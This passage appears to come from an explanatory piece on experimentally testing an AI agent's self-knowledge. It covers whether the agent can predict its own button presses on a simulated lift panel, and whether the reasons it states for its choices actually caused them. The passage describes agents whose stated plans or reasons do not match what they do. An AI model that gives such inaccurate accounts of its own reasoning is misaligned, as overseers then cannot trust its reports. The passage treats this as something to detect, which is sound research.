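When only the agent is right, it may be using information that isn't in the log. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The experimenter should also swap the roles, so that the other model works the panel and the agent's model predicts. But even a real advantage wouldn't show planning, because a model can internally run through a habitual sequence of steps as easily as a plan.

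When only the other model correctly predicts what the agent will do, it understands the agent's behaviour better than the agent does. The agent probably based its forecast on what a sensible investigator would do, much as Claude based its account of how it did a sum on the method schools teach. The agent might still have planned, since people who plan can be wrong about themselves in the same way.

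When both are wrong, the agent may just be inconsistent. If its most common next press came up in only 6 of the 20 runs, nobody could have reliably predicted the next press.

To learn about planning, the experimenter has to choose failures where habit and foresight lead to different presses. When gate 3 jams open, for example, an agent that plans should predict that it would reset the simulation before testing gate 2, and then do it. If it predicts a reset but goes straight to gate 2, it can describe a good plan but doesn't act on it. If it correctly predicts that it would go straight to gate 2, it knows what it will do but is following a bad habit.

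The experimenter can test the agent's reasons in the same way, because a reason implies a forecast of what the agent would do if that reason were absent. Suppose the agent says it opened gate 2 because it had just seen the lift work with every gate closed. The experimenter can go back to the moment before that test, change the result so that the lift doesn't move, and run the agent several more times. If it opens gate 2 just as often, the reason it gave didn't cause its choice. If it checks the lift first, the earlier result affected its choice, and the agent was right about at least one cause.
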